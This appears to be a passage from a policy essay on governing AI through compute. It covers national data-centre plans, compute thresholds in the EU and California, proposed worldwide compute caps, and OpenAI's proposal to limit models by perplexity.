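### National build-outs

Malaysia hosts data centres largely to earn money from foreign customers, but other governments expect more than revenue. The United Arab Emirates hopes to become a major AI power, and agreed in May 2025 to buy a large number of Nvidia chips for its company G42. The European Union wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its Commission president said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

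Leicht thinks most of these governments have not decided what their compute is for. He sets out four goals they might have:

- running AI at home for sensitive or urgent uses, such as power grids
- running all the AI the country uses
- training specialised models, for example on military data
- training frontier models.

Countries need different chips and buildings for different goals. A country that wants to process military secrets needs a small, very secure site, while one that wants to run all its own AI needs a lot of ordinary capacity and perhaps subsidies, because foreign data centres will often be cheaper. Training a frontier model also takes skilled researchers, and Leicht thinks every recent newcomer except xAI has failed despite spending heavily.

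In 2025 most national plans were for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years. That was 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the share will be smaller by the time the chips arrive. Leicht calls this a no man's land, too small for influence over others and not designed for any particular domestic need. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), but Europe's €30 billion budget is also too small, at about two weeks' worth of this year's world investment in data centres.

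The Emirates have a more realistic chance of gaining leverage. Leicht suggests they could hold back capacity to raise prices, as oil producers do, or rent it at a high price to a rich country that realized late that it needed compute. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, he adds, they could even switch sides and take their chips with them. But his best case of about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 looks smaller now. Nvidia alone is making 23 million this year, and the Emirates' share would be under 5 percent.

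The war with Iran showed that data centres are also vulnerable to attack. In its first days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and cloud services in the region failed. Large data centres are fixed targets, as Germany's synthetic oil plants were in 1944. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long Hormuz crisis probably wouldn't derail the worldwide growth in compute, but could slow construction and reduce Gulf investment in AI. Customers who might have rented Gulf compute as a safe alternative now have a reason to pay more elsewhere.

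### Training-compute thresholds

Some AI laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has stricter rules for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York has passed a similar law.

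Compute is a convenient test because a developer knows it before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until it exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the only test. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

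Algorithmic progress makes that objection stronger each year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If better methods cut the compute needed a-fold a year, it will take only 10^25 after:

ln 10 / ln a years

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |

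GPT-4, the best model when the EU was negotiating its AI Act, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by most estimates, which is above the law's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek V3 later matched GPT-4 with about 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as companies spend more on training. Grok 4 used about 50 times the European threshold, so a model trained with a tenth of its compute would still count as a systemic risk in 2026, even if it were far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt such models, but also more of the efficient, capable ones. The thresholds count only training compute, so they miss the capability a model gains from reasoning for longer when someone uses it.

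The European Commission can change its compute threshold and designate models below it, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. The thresholds are therefore workable as long as officials keep them current. Late updates would mostly mean some unnecessary paperwork and some missed models, which other rules may still cover.

### Proposals to cap compute

A cap uses the same number more strictly, because it forbids large training runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved. MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22.

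To hold AI at a fixed level, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall quickly. If methods improved sixfold a year, after five years it would have to be:

10^24 / 6^5 = about 1.3 × 10^20 operations

One H100 could do that in about four days, and no government can watch every chip. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers find better methods by running large experiments, which the treaty would also prevent. The draft restricts some research for the same reason. A cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as limit compute, but it would work only for a limited time.

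### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting the abilities of AI models directly. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

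perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. (Models work with pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) If it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or 4. On average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because models that predict text equally well get the same score no matter how much compute they used. It also has a long record as a measure of progress. OpenAI's 2020 experiments, for example, tracked prediction error.

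Jared Kaplan, who led those experiments and later co-founded Anthropic, replied four days after the proposal with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A developer could, for example, train a model to predict the test text slightly worse without making it less useful.

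Kaplan's third objection, which seems the most serious, is that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to score well on tasks. Much of the progress since September 2024 came from reasoning models, which improved largely through reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would not restrict this training, much as compute thresholds don't restrict better methods. Companies could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, but those tests are harder to agree on.

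### What each strategy needs to be true

The strategies depend on different assumptions, so they would not all fail together if compute turned out to matter less than people forecast.

| Strategy | What has to be true | If compute proves less decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling and renting chips | Rivals cannot make, smuggle or rent enough, and a lead of months matters | Most of the benefit disappears, but lost sales and retaliation remain |
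| Data centres for training frontier models | The country has the researchers and can keep buying new chips | Most of the money is wasted |
| Small, secure data centres for sensitive uses | The country uses AI for work it cannot safely send abroad | Still worth having |
| Training-compute thresholds | Compute roughly tracks danger, and officials update the number | Still useful as a first filter, with more exceptions |
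| Worldwide compute caps | Nearly every country enforces them, and methods improve slowly | Dangerous models could appear below the cap |
| Limits on perplexity | Text prediction tracks ability, and companies report it honestly | Largely unaffected |

The small secure data centre is the safest investment, because its value comes from the work done there. Thresholds are nearly as safe, because they are easy to apply and governments can change them. Both would also be useful if compute turned out to be decisive.

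Export controls are the hardest to judge. They have clearly made compute scarcer in China, and the limits on memory and chipmaking machines have held up better than the limits on chips, which can be smuggled or rented. But their value depends on how much a lead of several months matters. If it decides a war or lets one country automate research first, the benefits could outweigh all the drawbacks. If it only means that Chinese companies get each new AI capability half a year late, the United States will have given up much of Nvidia's Chinese market and helped provoke China's restrictions on rare earths for a fairly small gain.
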